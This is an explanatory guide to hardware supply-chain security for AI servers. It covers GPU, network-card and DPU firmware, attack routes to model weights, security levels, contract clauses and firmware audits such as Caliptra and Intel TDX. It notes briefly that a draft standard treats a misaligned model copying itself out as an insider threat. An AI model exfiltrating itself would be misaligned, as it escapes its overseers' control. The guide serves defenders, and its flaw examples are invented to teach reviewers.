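# Hardware Supply-Chain Security for AI Accelerators and Network Cards

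## The parts of an AI server and who can alter them

Hardware supply-chain security means making sure that a computer contains the parts its owner ordered, that those parts run the code their makers published, and that nothing was hidden or altered on the way. In AI data centres, it mainly concerns accelerators and network cards. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as a graphics processor (GPU), together with the card or module that carries it. A network card (NIC) connects a server to a network and has its own processor and software. Many companies handle these parts before an operator first switches them on.

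Both also handle a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so an attacker who copies the weights has the model. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe attackers who, rather than steal a model, would slow an AI system down or make its answers less accurate, and an altered accelerator could do either.

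### Inside an eight-GPU server

NVIDIA's DGX B300, for example, has eight B300 GPUs with 288 GB of memory each. Two NVSwitch chips link the GPUs to one another, and two Intel Xeon processors run the operating system. Eight ConnectX-8 network cards connect the server to the rest of the cluster. Two BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards containing a full computer, connect it to the storage and management networks.

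Nearly all of these parts run firmware, software that controls a device from below the server's operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, lists 21 firmware entries for this model, several of them for parts from outside suppliers. The list does not cover every part. In *The Secret Life of Supply Chains*, d'Antoine assessed a different server and counted about 76 components presumed to be active on each motherboard and another dozen on the network card.

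The GPU alone contains several small processors, which start in a fixed order. The first runs from a boot ROM, code that the factory sets permanently into the silicon. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, this processor checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, which in turn checks and loads the program that manages the GPU. This process, in which each piece of firmware runs only if its signature is valid, is called secure boot. The root of trust is the small part that everything else relies on and that nothing checks. It holds the device's identity keys or guards access to them.

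Not all GPU firmware is stored on the GPU. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced the start-up of an H100, an earlier NVIDIA GPU, and found that the ordinary driver includes the management program and copies it from the host into the GPU at start-up. Other firmware is stored in a flash memory chip on the board. According to an answer in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a second, external root of trust authenticates the contents of that flash and controls updates to them.

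The GPU must hold the weights unencrypted in its own memory to compute with them. The GPU's firmware can therefore access them, and so could a malicious version with a valid signature.

Network cards reach memory by another route, direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write a server's memory without going through the main processor. This is how a card keeps up with a fast network. The ConnectX-8 cards connect directly to the GPUs, and one card running at its full 800 gigabits per second could send out the entire contents of a GPU's memory in about three seconds. DPUs have similar access to the host's memory, which NVIDIA markets as a security feature. Its Argus software runs on the DPU and inspects the host's memory for signs of intrusion, even after an attacker has taken over the host. An attacker who compromised the DPU's firmware could use the same access to attack the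 host.

The host processor loads the weights and sends them to the GPUs. Gu and colleagues note that, by default, the host's administrators can also read GPU memory directly. Whoever controls the boot firmware, which runs before the operating system, can usually gain the same powers.

Operators manage the server remotely through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer alongside the host. It has its own network port and offers a remote keyboard, screen and disk. It runs even when too few power supplies are working for the server to boot. An attacker who controls the BMC would not need it to read GPU memory directly, because it can deliver firmware to parts that do. In one rack-scale system covered by Lenovo's *compute tray firmware* instructions, a single package sent through the BMC updates a second management controller, the processor and the GPUs.

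The remaining controllers are easy to overlook. PCIe switches and retimers route and refresh the signals between the processor, cards and GPUs, so unencrypted weights may pass through them. Programmable logic chips (CPLDs) typically control power and reset sequences. The cache drives encrypt their own contents, so their firmware handles the data before it is encrypted. The table combines the B300's parts with some that NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists for the older H100 and H200 servers.

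| Part | Where its firmware sits | Who supplies the part or its firmware | Path to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Boot ROM, board flash, and host disk with the driver | NVIDIA | Direct |
| NVSwitch | Flash on the GPU tray | NVIDIA | Carries traffic between GPUs |
| Network card | Flash on or beside the card | NVIDIA; Intel for some ports | DMA, and traffic between servers |
| DPU | Its own flash and storage | NVIDIA | DMA, and traffic from storage |
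| Host processor | Motherboard flash | Intel; server maker for boot firmware | Direct by default |
| BMC | Flash on its module | Server maker | Indirect, through firmware and remote control |
| GPU tray's management controller | Flash on the GPU tray | NVIDIA | Indirect, through GPU updates |
| PCIe switches and retimers | Small memory chips | Broadcom, Astera Labs | Carry traffic inside the server |
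| Drives | Inside the drive | Micron, Samsung, Kioxia and others | Any weights stored there |
| CPLDs and power supplies | Inside the part | Server maker, Delta, LiteOn | None direct; can disrupt operation |

### What the hardware does to protect itself

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects code and data even from the machine's own operating system. Confidential computing uses TEEs to protect data during processing. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key unavailable to the host's software, and devices cannot use direct memory access (DMA) to reach that private memory. NVIDIA extended confidential computing to GPUs with the H100. Data travels from the processor to the GPU in encrypted form, the GPU decrypts it into a protected region, and a firewall blocks the host from accessing that region.

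Gu and colleagues tested part of that firewall by reading every address in the 16-megabyte window through which a host accesses the H100's control registers. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields still returned values. This is good evidence that the firewall hides most controls, but weaker evidence that the rest are harmless, because NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do.

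Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, including the B300, also depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the host processor, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states. A compromised processor can therefore undo the GPU's protection. Commercial designs also leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

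Attestation gives an operator some way to check all this remotely. The device signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it has loaded, and a remote party compares the reported hashes with known good hashes, called reference values. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists support in the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3, among others. In one of its switch trays, NVIDIA gives the BMC, the processor's boot firmware, the NVSwitch and a programmable chip their own external roots of trust, each of which reports on both itself and the part it protects. The B300's firmware list includes no such root of trust for the power supplies, the drives or the Broadcom switch. Those parts may check their own firmware internally, but an operator would have to ask their makers for proof.

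### From chip design to firmware update

An accelerator begins as a circuit description, and the company whose name is on the chip writes only some of it. The rest comes as licensed blocks, which d'Antoine compares to the libraries programmers import into software. One chip can contain work from tens or even hundreds of vendors. A malicious change at this stage reaches every chip of that design, and if it is in the boot ROM, no firmware update can remove it. A change to a popular licensed block could reach several companies' products. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023.

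The foundry then prints the circuits onto silicon using a set of masks, so altering a mask alters every chip made from it. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or a supplier of licensed blocks that tampers with the circuits for multiplying and adding so that they wear out early. The chip passes the designer's tests after manufacture but later makes errors in use. This is a research scenario, not a reported incident, but it shows why passing those tests does not rule out tampering.

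Packaging joins the finished chip to its memory and seals them into one unit. An attacker at this stage could add or substitute a chip inside the package, in a whole production lot or only in selected units. D'Antoine relays estimates by the hardware researcher Andrew "bunnie" Huang that an implant connected by fine wires would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars, and a slimmer kind that bonds directly to the chip next to it would cost a few hundred thousand. An AI accelerator would probably cost more to alter because its memory is packed tightly around the main chip. Even so, some attackers other than governments could afford these sums.

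At board assembly, a contract manufacturer solders the chip packages and hundreds of smaller components onto the board. Someone on the line could swap one component for another, add one, or load altered firmware into the flash. Such a change would usually affect a batch of boards. Responsibility is already divided among several companies by this stage. According to d'Antoine's outline of the server maker Supermicro, a separate company, Ablecom, coordinates the contract manufacturers and stores their output before Supermicro assembles servers in San Jose, the Netherlands or Taiwan.

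Server makers add their own parts and firmware. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes a server with the same GPU model, eight to a board, but in Supermicro's chassis and with different power supplies. Cisco runs its own BMC firmware on its GPU server. An attacker inside one server maker could therefore reach that company's whole product line without affecting a competitor's, even where the GPUs are identical. Parts also vary within a single server model. The H100 list includes power supplies from two makers and drives from three. An auditor has to inventory the machines that were delivered, because the model name does not determine exactly which parts they contain.

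Tampering during shipping affects the fewest machines but allows the most precise targeting. NVIDIA's annual report of February 2026 lists equipment makers, system integrators and distributors among the company's direct customers and places most of its supply chain in Asia. A crate may change hands several times. Someone who opens it can alter only the machines inside, perhaps one or a few dozen, but by then the label shows who will use them. A saboteur at the foundry doesn't know who will use the chips and must design for software that may not exist yet.

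Firmware updates can alter a server's parts for as long as it is in use. NVIDIA packages the firmware for the B300's system components and GPU tray in one archive. An attacker who controls the vendor's build system or signing keys could get malicious firmware to every customer that installs the release, even years after delivery. An attacker who alters the download without a signing key can do much less, because any part with working secure boot will reject the altered firmware.

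*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that hardware backdoors need not be a concern in most security situations, but become one when the adversary is a leading state. In that case, a backdoor might be inserted at NVIDIA, the foundry TSMC, the memory maker Micron, or Intel. This distinction seems fair. Firmware deserves attention in either case, since d'Antoine expects most hardware implants to work by assisting a software backdoor.

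### Vulnerability, backdoor, counterfeit and tampering

A part can be unsafe in four ways, and a check that catches one may be useless against another.

A vulnerability is an accidental flaw in a genuine product. The August 2026 B300 release, for example, includes security updates for potential vulnerabilities in the GPU tray. Flawed firmware carries the right signature and matches its reference value, so attestation can confirm the version but will not find the bug. Finding it takes code review and testing, and fixing it takes prompt updates.

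A backdoor is a hidden means of access or control that someone put in deliberately. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the example of the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, a security device whose built-in backdoor let government officials read private data. The maker's signature offers no protection if the maker, or someone with its access, installed the backdoor. Reviewers can search source code for a backdoor in firmware, but finding one in the circuits requires examining the design or the chip. Intent is hard to establish in either case. D'Antoine describes "bugdoors", deliberate flaws that look like ordinary programming mistakes. The operator's repair is often the same whether or not the flaw was deliberate, but intent matters more when deciding whether to keep buying from the supplier.

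Counterfeits are parts passed off as something they are not, including cheap copies and chips salvaged from electronic waste. D'Antoine considers them the most likely supply-chain problem, usually motivated by profit and resulting in unreliable hardware. Purchase records and electrical tests help to find them, as do cryptographic identities on parts that have them. For example, NVIDIA burns a unique key into each GPU during manufacture, and a fake without such a key cannot produce a valid signature. Voltage regulators on the same board have no key, so this check cannot identify counterfeit ones.

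Tampering after manufacture alters a genuine part. If the attacker replaced the firmware, comparing it with reference values should expose the change, provided that the root of trust still works. If the attacker soldered an extra component onto the board, the GPU's key remains authentic and its firmware hashes may all match, so finding the component depends on physically inspecting the board against a known good one. This is why Thiergart and colleagues list physical inspection and tamper detection alongside counterfeit detection.

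## Choosing threats and writing purchase requirements

An operator has to decide which attackers it wants to stop before it orders any hardware, because different attackers require very different contract terms. Purchase records and electrical tests may keep out counterfeits, but protecting against a state that could alter a chip's design takes years of work with the chip's maker.

### RAND's attacker categories and security levels

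*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institute RAND (2024), sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, meaning the people, money, expertise and access behind an operation. It defines a security level for each category, from SL1 to SL5. It also lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, with expert ratings from 1 to 5 of how feasible each one is for each category of attacker. As a rule, a defence belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it stops. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

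| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Recent devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Review of suppliers' security; security updates, including firmware, within about 21 days on production systems |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Reputable suppliers without allegations of espionage; critical updates within about seven days |
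| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Source-code audits of all hardware; confidential computing that also resists physical attack |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Parts made in-house or by suppliers that a highly reliable source has vetted; formal verification, a mathematical proof of correctness, for key components |

The largest change for a hardware buyer comes between SL3, where the buyer can rely on a supplier's reputation, and SL4, where someone has to audit the code. RAND called network cards and GPUs a particularly large gap in such auditing.

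The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Their estimates for supply-chain attacks also varied widely. The SL4 and SL5 lists are therefore best read as informed guesses about which measures would be enough.

The feasibility scores also describe a single operation, but a determined attacker will try more than once. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The SL4 category includes states that can run more than 100 such operations a year.

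RAND does not prescribe a security level for any particular model. An operator can choose one by considering what the servers will hold over their whole working life and who would want it. A server bought for today's model may run a far more sensitive one in three years, and missing circuits can't be added then. The operator also has to decide which harms to guard against, because the 2024 levels cover only theft of the weights. Protecting against sabotage takes further requirements. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scheme to research ideas, but those also exist in conversations and people's memories, which better hardware does little to protect.

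In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators can now build SL5 facilities with proven technologies, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. That design is for running trained models, so it doesn't show how to protect a large training cluster.

### The SL5 Standard's threat model and hardware features

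The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues begins to turn SL5 into requirements that an operator can put in a contract. Version 0.1, from March 2026, assumes an attack operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers can spend years and up to $1 billion on one target, using access that their state has built up over decades. The standard's main use case is an AI company close to fully automating its own research.

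The draft covers theft, sabotage and disruption, and aims to protect model weights, research software, and models' inputs and outputs. It treats a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but version 0.1 has no measures specific to that threat.

Contracts for accelerators should require a root of trust with an identity key that the maker installs during manufacture, in storage that the host cannot reach. The accelerator must also control access to its own memory. It must block host access before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting any output before it restores that access. Even a host administrator must be unable to override these controls. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs would not qualify, because their memory isolation relies on the host processor.

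Accelerators must encrypt traffic on the links between them, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and authenticate one another without relying on the host. Tamper protection must cover the compute cores and any memory that holds unencrypted data, as well as the root of trust.

The accelerator must also refuse unsigned code, including the small programs that carry out a model's calculations. Signatures alone would not be enough, because a compromised host could combine approved, individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks the weights. Firmware could prevent this by accepting operations only in an approved order, as the 2024 research design Ascend-CC demonstrates. Alternatively, the operator could allow only larger, combined programs that it has verified do not leak data, separately or together. This is more work for the operator but does not need the vendor's cooperation.

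### Why the vendor needs the terms early

Most of these features are circuits, so the vendor must include them before tapeout, when it sends the finished design to the foundry. Changing them later requires new masks and new chips. Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to redesign an accelerator, so the companies would have to ask for the features years before they knew whether they needed them.

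Even some firmware requirements have this deadline. The Open Compute Project (OCP), through which data-centre operators and equipment makers share designs, released its S.O.L.I.D. requirements in January 2026. They require signatures that should withstand quantum computers (Hummel, 2026, *Requirements*). The first signature check runs from the boot ROM, so a chip whose ROM and circuits cannot check the new signatures will never be able to.

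S.O.L.I.D. is a public list of security requirements that buyers can start from. It requires devices to refuse to roll back to older firmware with known flaws, and to measure everything that affects their security, including whether debugging is on. Vendors declare their own compliance, and outside reviewers check the declarations under OCP's S.A.F.E. programme. Tetrel, a firm that carries out such reviews, describes the requirements in *Open Compute Project* as the minimum that cloud providers expect.

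Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* suggests involving the reviewer while the architecture is still a draft. The reviewer would ask whether the design has a dedicated root of trust, whether its update process can handle the new signatures, and how it isolates devices on the server's internal PCIe links. The article argues that a fix at that stage takes only meeting time. The article promotes a company that sells these reviews, and OCP does not prescribe this workflow.

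The argument has some independent support, though. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 NIST workshop where a University of Florida researcher also placed the security architecture in the specification and planning phases. Participants noted how much the costs of fixing hardware and software differ.

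A buyer should check which parts of S.O.L.I.D. apply to each product. According to Semiconductor Engineering's summary, accelerators must meet the root-of-trust category, but network cards don't have to. That category requires protection against side-channel analysis and fault injection, in which an attacker causes errors in a chip to get past its checks. A network card still needs a root of trust to measure its firmware, but a buyer who wants it to resist those attacks must add a clause requiring this. The summary doesn't list DPUs separately, so their buyers should ask for both the networking and the root-of-trust requirements.

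### Suppliers, subcontractors and bills of materials

For the rest of the supply chain, Thiergart and colleagues rely on Special Publication 800-161, a general guide to supply-chain risk from the US standards agency NIST. In ten of their controls, they tell the operator to apply it. One is an inventory of direct suppliers that records what each provides, which system uses it and how critical it is. Another requires the main contractor to put the buyer's security terms into its subcontracts. The buyer must also investigate suppliers four or five steps away.

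Other controls cover continuous assessment of suppliers, screening of people with access to hardware development, and several sources for critical components where feasible.

Before accepting a delivery, the operator tests a sample of the accelerators to check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling works well for finding a missing feature, because every unit would lack it. It works much less well for finding tampering that affects only some units. If someone altered 5 accelerators in a delivery of 1,000 and the operator tested 50, the sample would have about a 23% chance of including an altered one, and even then the tests might not detect the change.

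A bill of materials lists a product's components. S.O.L.I.D. requires one for software, including firmware, with every production release. When researchers publish a flaw in a common library, the operator can look up which devices contain it. S.O.L.I.D. does not require a hardware bill of materials, which lists the components on a board with their makers and part numbers. The buyer should ask for that list separately, by serial number, since parts vary within a model.

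Both lists come from the supplier and will not include a hidden implant, but an inspector can compare the board against them. Suppliers' promises are worth checking. Hummel notes that vendors have not reliably delivered memory modules with their configuration data locked against changes, and prefers to have the server lock the data at start-up.

### Ranking the parts of one server

An operator with limited time and bargaining power can rank parts by three properties. The example below scores a server like the DGX B300 with its default settings, and higher numbers mean more risk.

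Each part gets three scores, which are multiplied so that parts that are risky in all three ways rank highest. For access to unencrypted weights, a part scores 3 if it can read them in memory, 2 if it carries them or can take over a part that reads them, 1 if it only stores copies that the operator can encrypt, and 0 otherwise. For silent updates, a part scores 3 if it has its own operating system and network connection, and 2 if it takes updates through another part. For inspection, a part scores 3 if its firmware is closed and hard to extract, and 2 if the operator can examine much of it.

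| Part | Access to weights | Silent update | Hard to inspect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| Network card | 3 | 2 | 3 | 18 |
| DPU | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| BMC | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Host boot firmware | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| PCIe switches and retimers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Drives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Power supplies | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The scores are rough judgments, and the operator's settings can change them. Limiting the network card's memory access would lower its first score only to 2, because the card would still carry weights between servers. Encrypting that traffic helps against the card only if the encryption happens before the data reaches it. The scores also depend on the threat. For sabotage, the first column should measure the ability to stop or corrupt a training run, and the power supplies would no longer score zero.

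The three parts at the top justify the hardest negotiations. Their clauses might look like this, with a test for each and the latest time to agree it:

| Part | Clause | Test or evidence | Agree before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | The GPU controls host access to its protected memory, and host software cannot override it | An administrator tries to read that memory | Tapeout |
| GPU | The GPU encrypts its links to other GPUs | An outside laboratory's report | Tapeout |
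| Network card, DPU | The root of trust resists fault injection and side-channel analysis | An outside laboratory's report | Tapeout |
| DPU | The DPU accepts an update only if the maker and the operator have both signed it | The operator offers an update with the maker's signature alone | Tapeout |
| All three | The device rejects unsigned and outdated firmware | The operator offers one of each | Tapeout |
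| All three | The maker supplies reference values and a software bill of materials with each release | The operator compares a device's attestation with the values | Order |
| All three | The seller supplies a hardware bill of materials and gives notice before substituting a part | Inspectors compare sampled boards with the list | Order |
| All three | The seller reports vulnerabilities within a fixed number of days and binds its subcontractors to do the same | The seller shows the subcontract terms | Order |

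The double signature, which S.O.L.I.D. prefers but does not require, guards against silent updates. Someone who stole the maker's signing key could not install firmware without the operator's approval. The operator may not be able to read the code it approves, so the clause is more useful alongside an independent review.

### Few suppliers and little leverage

Most buyers cannot make a seller accept these terms. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time. Where there are too few suppliers, they tell operators to use other safeguards instead. They also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme as a possible source for some components, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

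A second supplier would not always help anyway. For encrypted connections between sites, the draft requires two encryption devices from different makers in series, so an attacker has to break both. But if two makes of GPU each hold a full copy of the weights, a thief needs to compromise only one of them, so the second supplier gives the thief another target. A second supplier does help against sabotage, because a fault in one make leaves the other running.

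Smaller buyers can gain some bargaining power from the cloud providers' demands. If the largest customers already expect S.O.L.I.D., a vendor loses little by promising the same features to everyone. This helps less with requirements beyond that minimum, such as memory isolation that does not depend on the host.

The documents also leave much of the detail to the operator. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection but lets each organisation choose the mechanism according to its own threats. Hummel asks vendors to follow the spirit of S.O.L.I.D. during design and describes its requirements as practical guidance, not definite specifications. Such guidance suits engineers working together, but a buyer would struggle to enforce it in a dispute, so each clause needs its own test. The names of the production stages also need defining, since the industry has no standard way to divide up the chip supply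 chain, as an Intel engineer told the NIST workshop.

Rekhi and colleagues report that companies struggle to measure the return on supply-chain security, so staff who find a weakness have trouble justifying the expense of a fix to their managers.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that this is why governments should pay for part of the work. AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from an attack. If a foreign state planted a backdoor for use in a war, the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. A company that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that did not. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government release some of its anti-tamper technology to chip makers, fund research into secure AI hardware and set up laboratories to attack it. The Department of Commerce would map the supply chain down to individual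 components and shipping routes.

The argument is strongest for technology that no single buyer can order. A chip maker could build a released anti-tamper design into its standard products, and every customer would benefit. Nevo acknowledges that the government has held back some of this technology because it is sensitive, so a release might be slow or partial. Another of Nevo's proposals is a government list of trusted suppliers. This would spare each operator the work of vetting them, but strict entry standards could further narrow the choice of suppliers. Nevo also suggests public investment in domestic production of the most critical components, which could add suppliers but would take much longer than writing a list.

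## Reviewing firmware source code

A valid signature shows who released the firmware but not whether it is safe, so somebody has to read the code. Vendors are reluctant to show source code to every customer who asks. Many data-centre operators therefore paid outside experts to audit the devices they bought, but Microsoft pointed out in 2023 that usually only the operator that arranged an audit got any assurance from it.

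The Open Compute Project (OCP) launched its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) programme in October 2023 to replace these separate audits with one that every customer can use. An outside firm approved by OCP, called a security review provider, reads the code in confidence and writes a summary that the vendor can publish. The aims listed in *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* include reviewing updates continuously and overcoming vendors' competitive objections to sharing source code.

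### Choosing a reviewer and handing over the code

The vendor chooses the reviewer from OCP's list. To join the list, a firm applies to OCP, which checks it against published criteria. The firm then signs agreements and pays a fee. Atredis Partners and IOActive (*OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*) were two of the first three providers, and IOActive also co-wrote the requirements that all providers must meet.

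These firms know the subject well, but they depend on vendors for repeat business, so they have a reason to avoid disputes with them. An operator with enough bargaining power could ask the vendor to let it approve the firm and to change firms every few years. The operator should look for a firm that has experience with the same kind of device and, if physical tests are wanted, a suitable laboratory.

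Every audit starts with a threat model, a description of who might attack the device and how. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains the process from the perspective of NCC Group, another review provider. If the vendor already has a threat model, the reviewer checks that it is complete and matches the current design. Otherwise the reviewer writes one. A network card's model might include hostile packets, a compromised host that sends commands to the card, and a thief who examines the card on a workbench.

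Omissions in the threat model affect the rest of the review. If the model assumes an honest host, for example, reviewers may spend little time on the commands the host can send. As a partial safeguard, each review compares the vendor's threat model with OCP's own list of common threats.

The vendor gives the reviewer design documents that customers never see, along with circuit diagrams, data sheets and a board layout showing where each component sits. It also gives the reviewer access to its engineers and source code. Reviewers examine the build process too, because a compromised build server can add malicious code to the firmware even if the source code is clean. If the vendor withholds too much, the reviewer can refuse to issue the summary report.

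### What reviewers look for

S.A.F.E. reviews come in three scopes, each including the previous one. Scope 1 covers the code and architecture of a single device. Tetrel defines it by the routes into the chip from outside, such as external flash memory, debug ports and the PCIe connection to the host. Reviewers read the boot ROM and the updatable firmware, and look especially closely at updates, debugging, key handling and commands that require no login.

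The following fragments are invented, but each contains a common type of flaw. The first handles a message that gives the card a name:

```c
char name[32];
memcpy(name, msg->data, msg->length);
```

The code sets aside 32 bytes and then copies as many bytes as the sender specifies. A longer message overwrites whatever comes next in memory and may let the sender take control of the processor. To find such flaws, a reviewer traces each number that arrives from outside to the place where the code uses it, and checks that the code compares it with a limit first. Here, adding a line that rejects lengths above 32 would fix the problem.

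The second fragment is part of a list of commands:

```c
case CMD_READ_MEMORY:   /* factory test */
    return read_memory(msg->address, msg->length);
```

Engineers need test commands on the production line, but on a delivered card, even a test command that works as intended could give anyone who can send commands access to the card's keys. Reviewers list every command the firmware accepts and compare the list with the documentation. They also ask what disables the test commands before shipping and whether anyone can enable them again.

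In the third fragment, the firmware decides whether to run a new image:

```c
if (image->flags & RECOVERY)
    return start(image);
if (!signature_valid(image))
    return halt();
return start(image);
```

The signature check works, but the recovery flag is part of the image, so whoever prepares the image can set the flag and skip the check. An operator that tests a delivered card by sending it an ordinary unsigned image would see the card reject the image and conclude that secure boot works. A reviewer who traces every path that leads to `start` would find the one that skips the check.

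Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts inside the device, such as the main processor, a security processor and a TEE. At this scope, reviewers also read the hardware description, the code the vendor generates its circuits from. Kondziela and colleagues found unclear boundaries in one product between the main system and a newly developed TEE, so one could be used to attack the other.

Scope 3 covers physical attacks and requires the hardware itself. Reviewers try to cause faults with electrical, electromagnetic or optical disturbances, and measure whether the device leaks secrets through side channels. Kondziela and colleagues recently injected faults into a device's main chip to try to bypass secure boot, and soon showed that the attack was plausible.

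A vendor can mix scopes within one product, for example Scope 3 for the root of trust and Scope 2 for everything else, so a buyer cannot tell from the label "S.A.F.E. approved" how deep the review went. A buyer whose contract requires a network card to resist fault injection should ask for Scope 3 on the card's root of trust and check the published scope document.

### Findings, retests and the signed report

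During the audit, the vendor receives findings every week and then a confidential final report with suggested fixes. The vendor makes the fixes and asks for a retest. When it is satisfied, it can request the short-form report, which lists the final results and a severity score for each finding but leaves out code identifiers, such as function names.

The reviewer signs a report that identifies the firmware by its hash. Changing one bit would produce a different hash, so the report applies to a single release. An operator can check that the hash matches the firmware on its card, but proving that the firmware was built from the reviewed source code is a separate task.

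For the next release, the vendor gives the reviewer the differences between the old and new versions. The reviewer updates the threat model, reads the changes and looks for side effects on older code. IOActive, which sells these reviews, anticipates that this will take 75–90% less code-review effort than the first assessment, but that depends on how well reviewers find the side effects. For example, an update might shorten a name field from 64 bytes to 32 by changing one line, while a length check in another file still allows 64.

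Microsoft has made some of these audits compulsory. Many network cards carry an option ROM, a small program that the host's boot firmware runs at start-up. On most servers, it needs a Microsoft signature to run under secure boot. Pratishtha (2025) announced in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates* that companies submitting such programs must undergo an independent code audit every year from October 2025. According to IOActive, a Scope 1 review under S.A.F.E. is the minimum. A signed option ROM is weak evidence about the rest of the card, because the card's own processor runs separate firmware that the company does not submit to Microsoft.

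NCC Group announced an early public report on Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, and IOActive's *Introduction & Importance of OCP S.A.F.E* (2026) links to another, a 2023 threat-modelling report on a storage product from the memory maker SK hynix. Neither report covers an accelerator or a network card. Buyers should search OCP's public repository for their exact model and firmware hash. If there is no entry, they can ask the vendor to share, under a confidentiality agreement, the results of any review it commissioned but did not publish.

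### The Caliptra audit

Caliptra's audit is unusually well documented because the detailed report is public as well as the summary. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project, and chip makers can build its root of trust into their own products. According to *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023), two NCC Group consultants spent 30 person-days in August and September 2023 reviewing the boot ROM, the first updatable code that the ROM starts, and the firmware that then provides services to the rest of the chip.

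They reported 26 findings:

| Severity | Findings |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 5 |
| Low | 6 |
| Informational | 13 |

One of the high-severity flaws could have defeated secure boot. Caliptra checked firmware with a hashing circuit that other parts of the chip could also use, and its method of reserving the circuit left a brief gap. A malicious component on the same chip could use that gap to make Caliptra verify a clean image but run a malicious one. The other flaw affected attestation. Adding an entry to Caliptra's record of measurements could change the key it used to sign for a different entry, so the signature might no longer match the certificate sent with it.

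NCC Group retested the code in the second week of October and found a new medium-severity weakness in the defences against fault injection. The developers fixed that within days too. They fixed 25 of the 26 findings. The consultants' table marks the other, an informational item, as an accepted risk, although they write in their summary that the team fixed every finding.

The fixes did not resolve every issue the consultants raised. The consultants compared adding software defences against fault injection to a game of whack-a-mole, since developers must protect many separate places and can easily miss one. They recommended adding sensors to the silicon in a future version. They also had to use an outdated specification for part of the work, because only members of the standards body could access the new draft.

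In thirty days, reviewers found a way around secure boot in Caliptra's code, which four large companies had backed. That is a strong argument for paying for such reviews, but the code may have other flaws. The results apply only to the code as it was in 2023, not to the products that contain it. A chip maker can integrate a sound root of trust badly, and Tetrel and other firms offer separate audits of that integration.

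### Three reviews of Intel TDX

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is a TEE for virtual machines. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on this kind of host-processor protection. Three teams have reviewed TDX's source code with Intel's help, outside S.A.F.E. and with more time than the Caliptra auditors had.

Google Project Zero (2023), a team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities, and Google Cloud examined version 1.0 of Intel TDX before Intel released it. Microsoft researchers then reviewed version 1.5, and *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes that review. Google examined version 1.5 in 2025, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The table also draws on SecurityWeek's *Google Audit Finds Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX*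 and Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*.

| | Google, 2023 | Microsoft, 2024 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX version | 1.0, before release | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Duration | Nine months | Four months | Five months |
| Way of running the code | No TDX hardware | Purpose-built emulator | A machine with TDX |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 10 | 6 | 5 |

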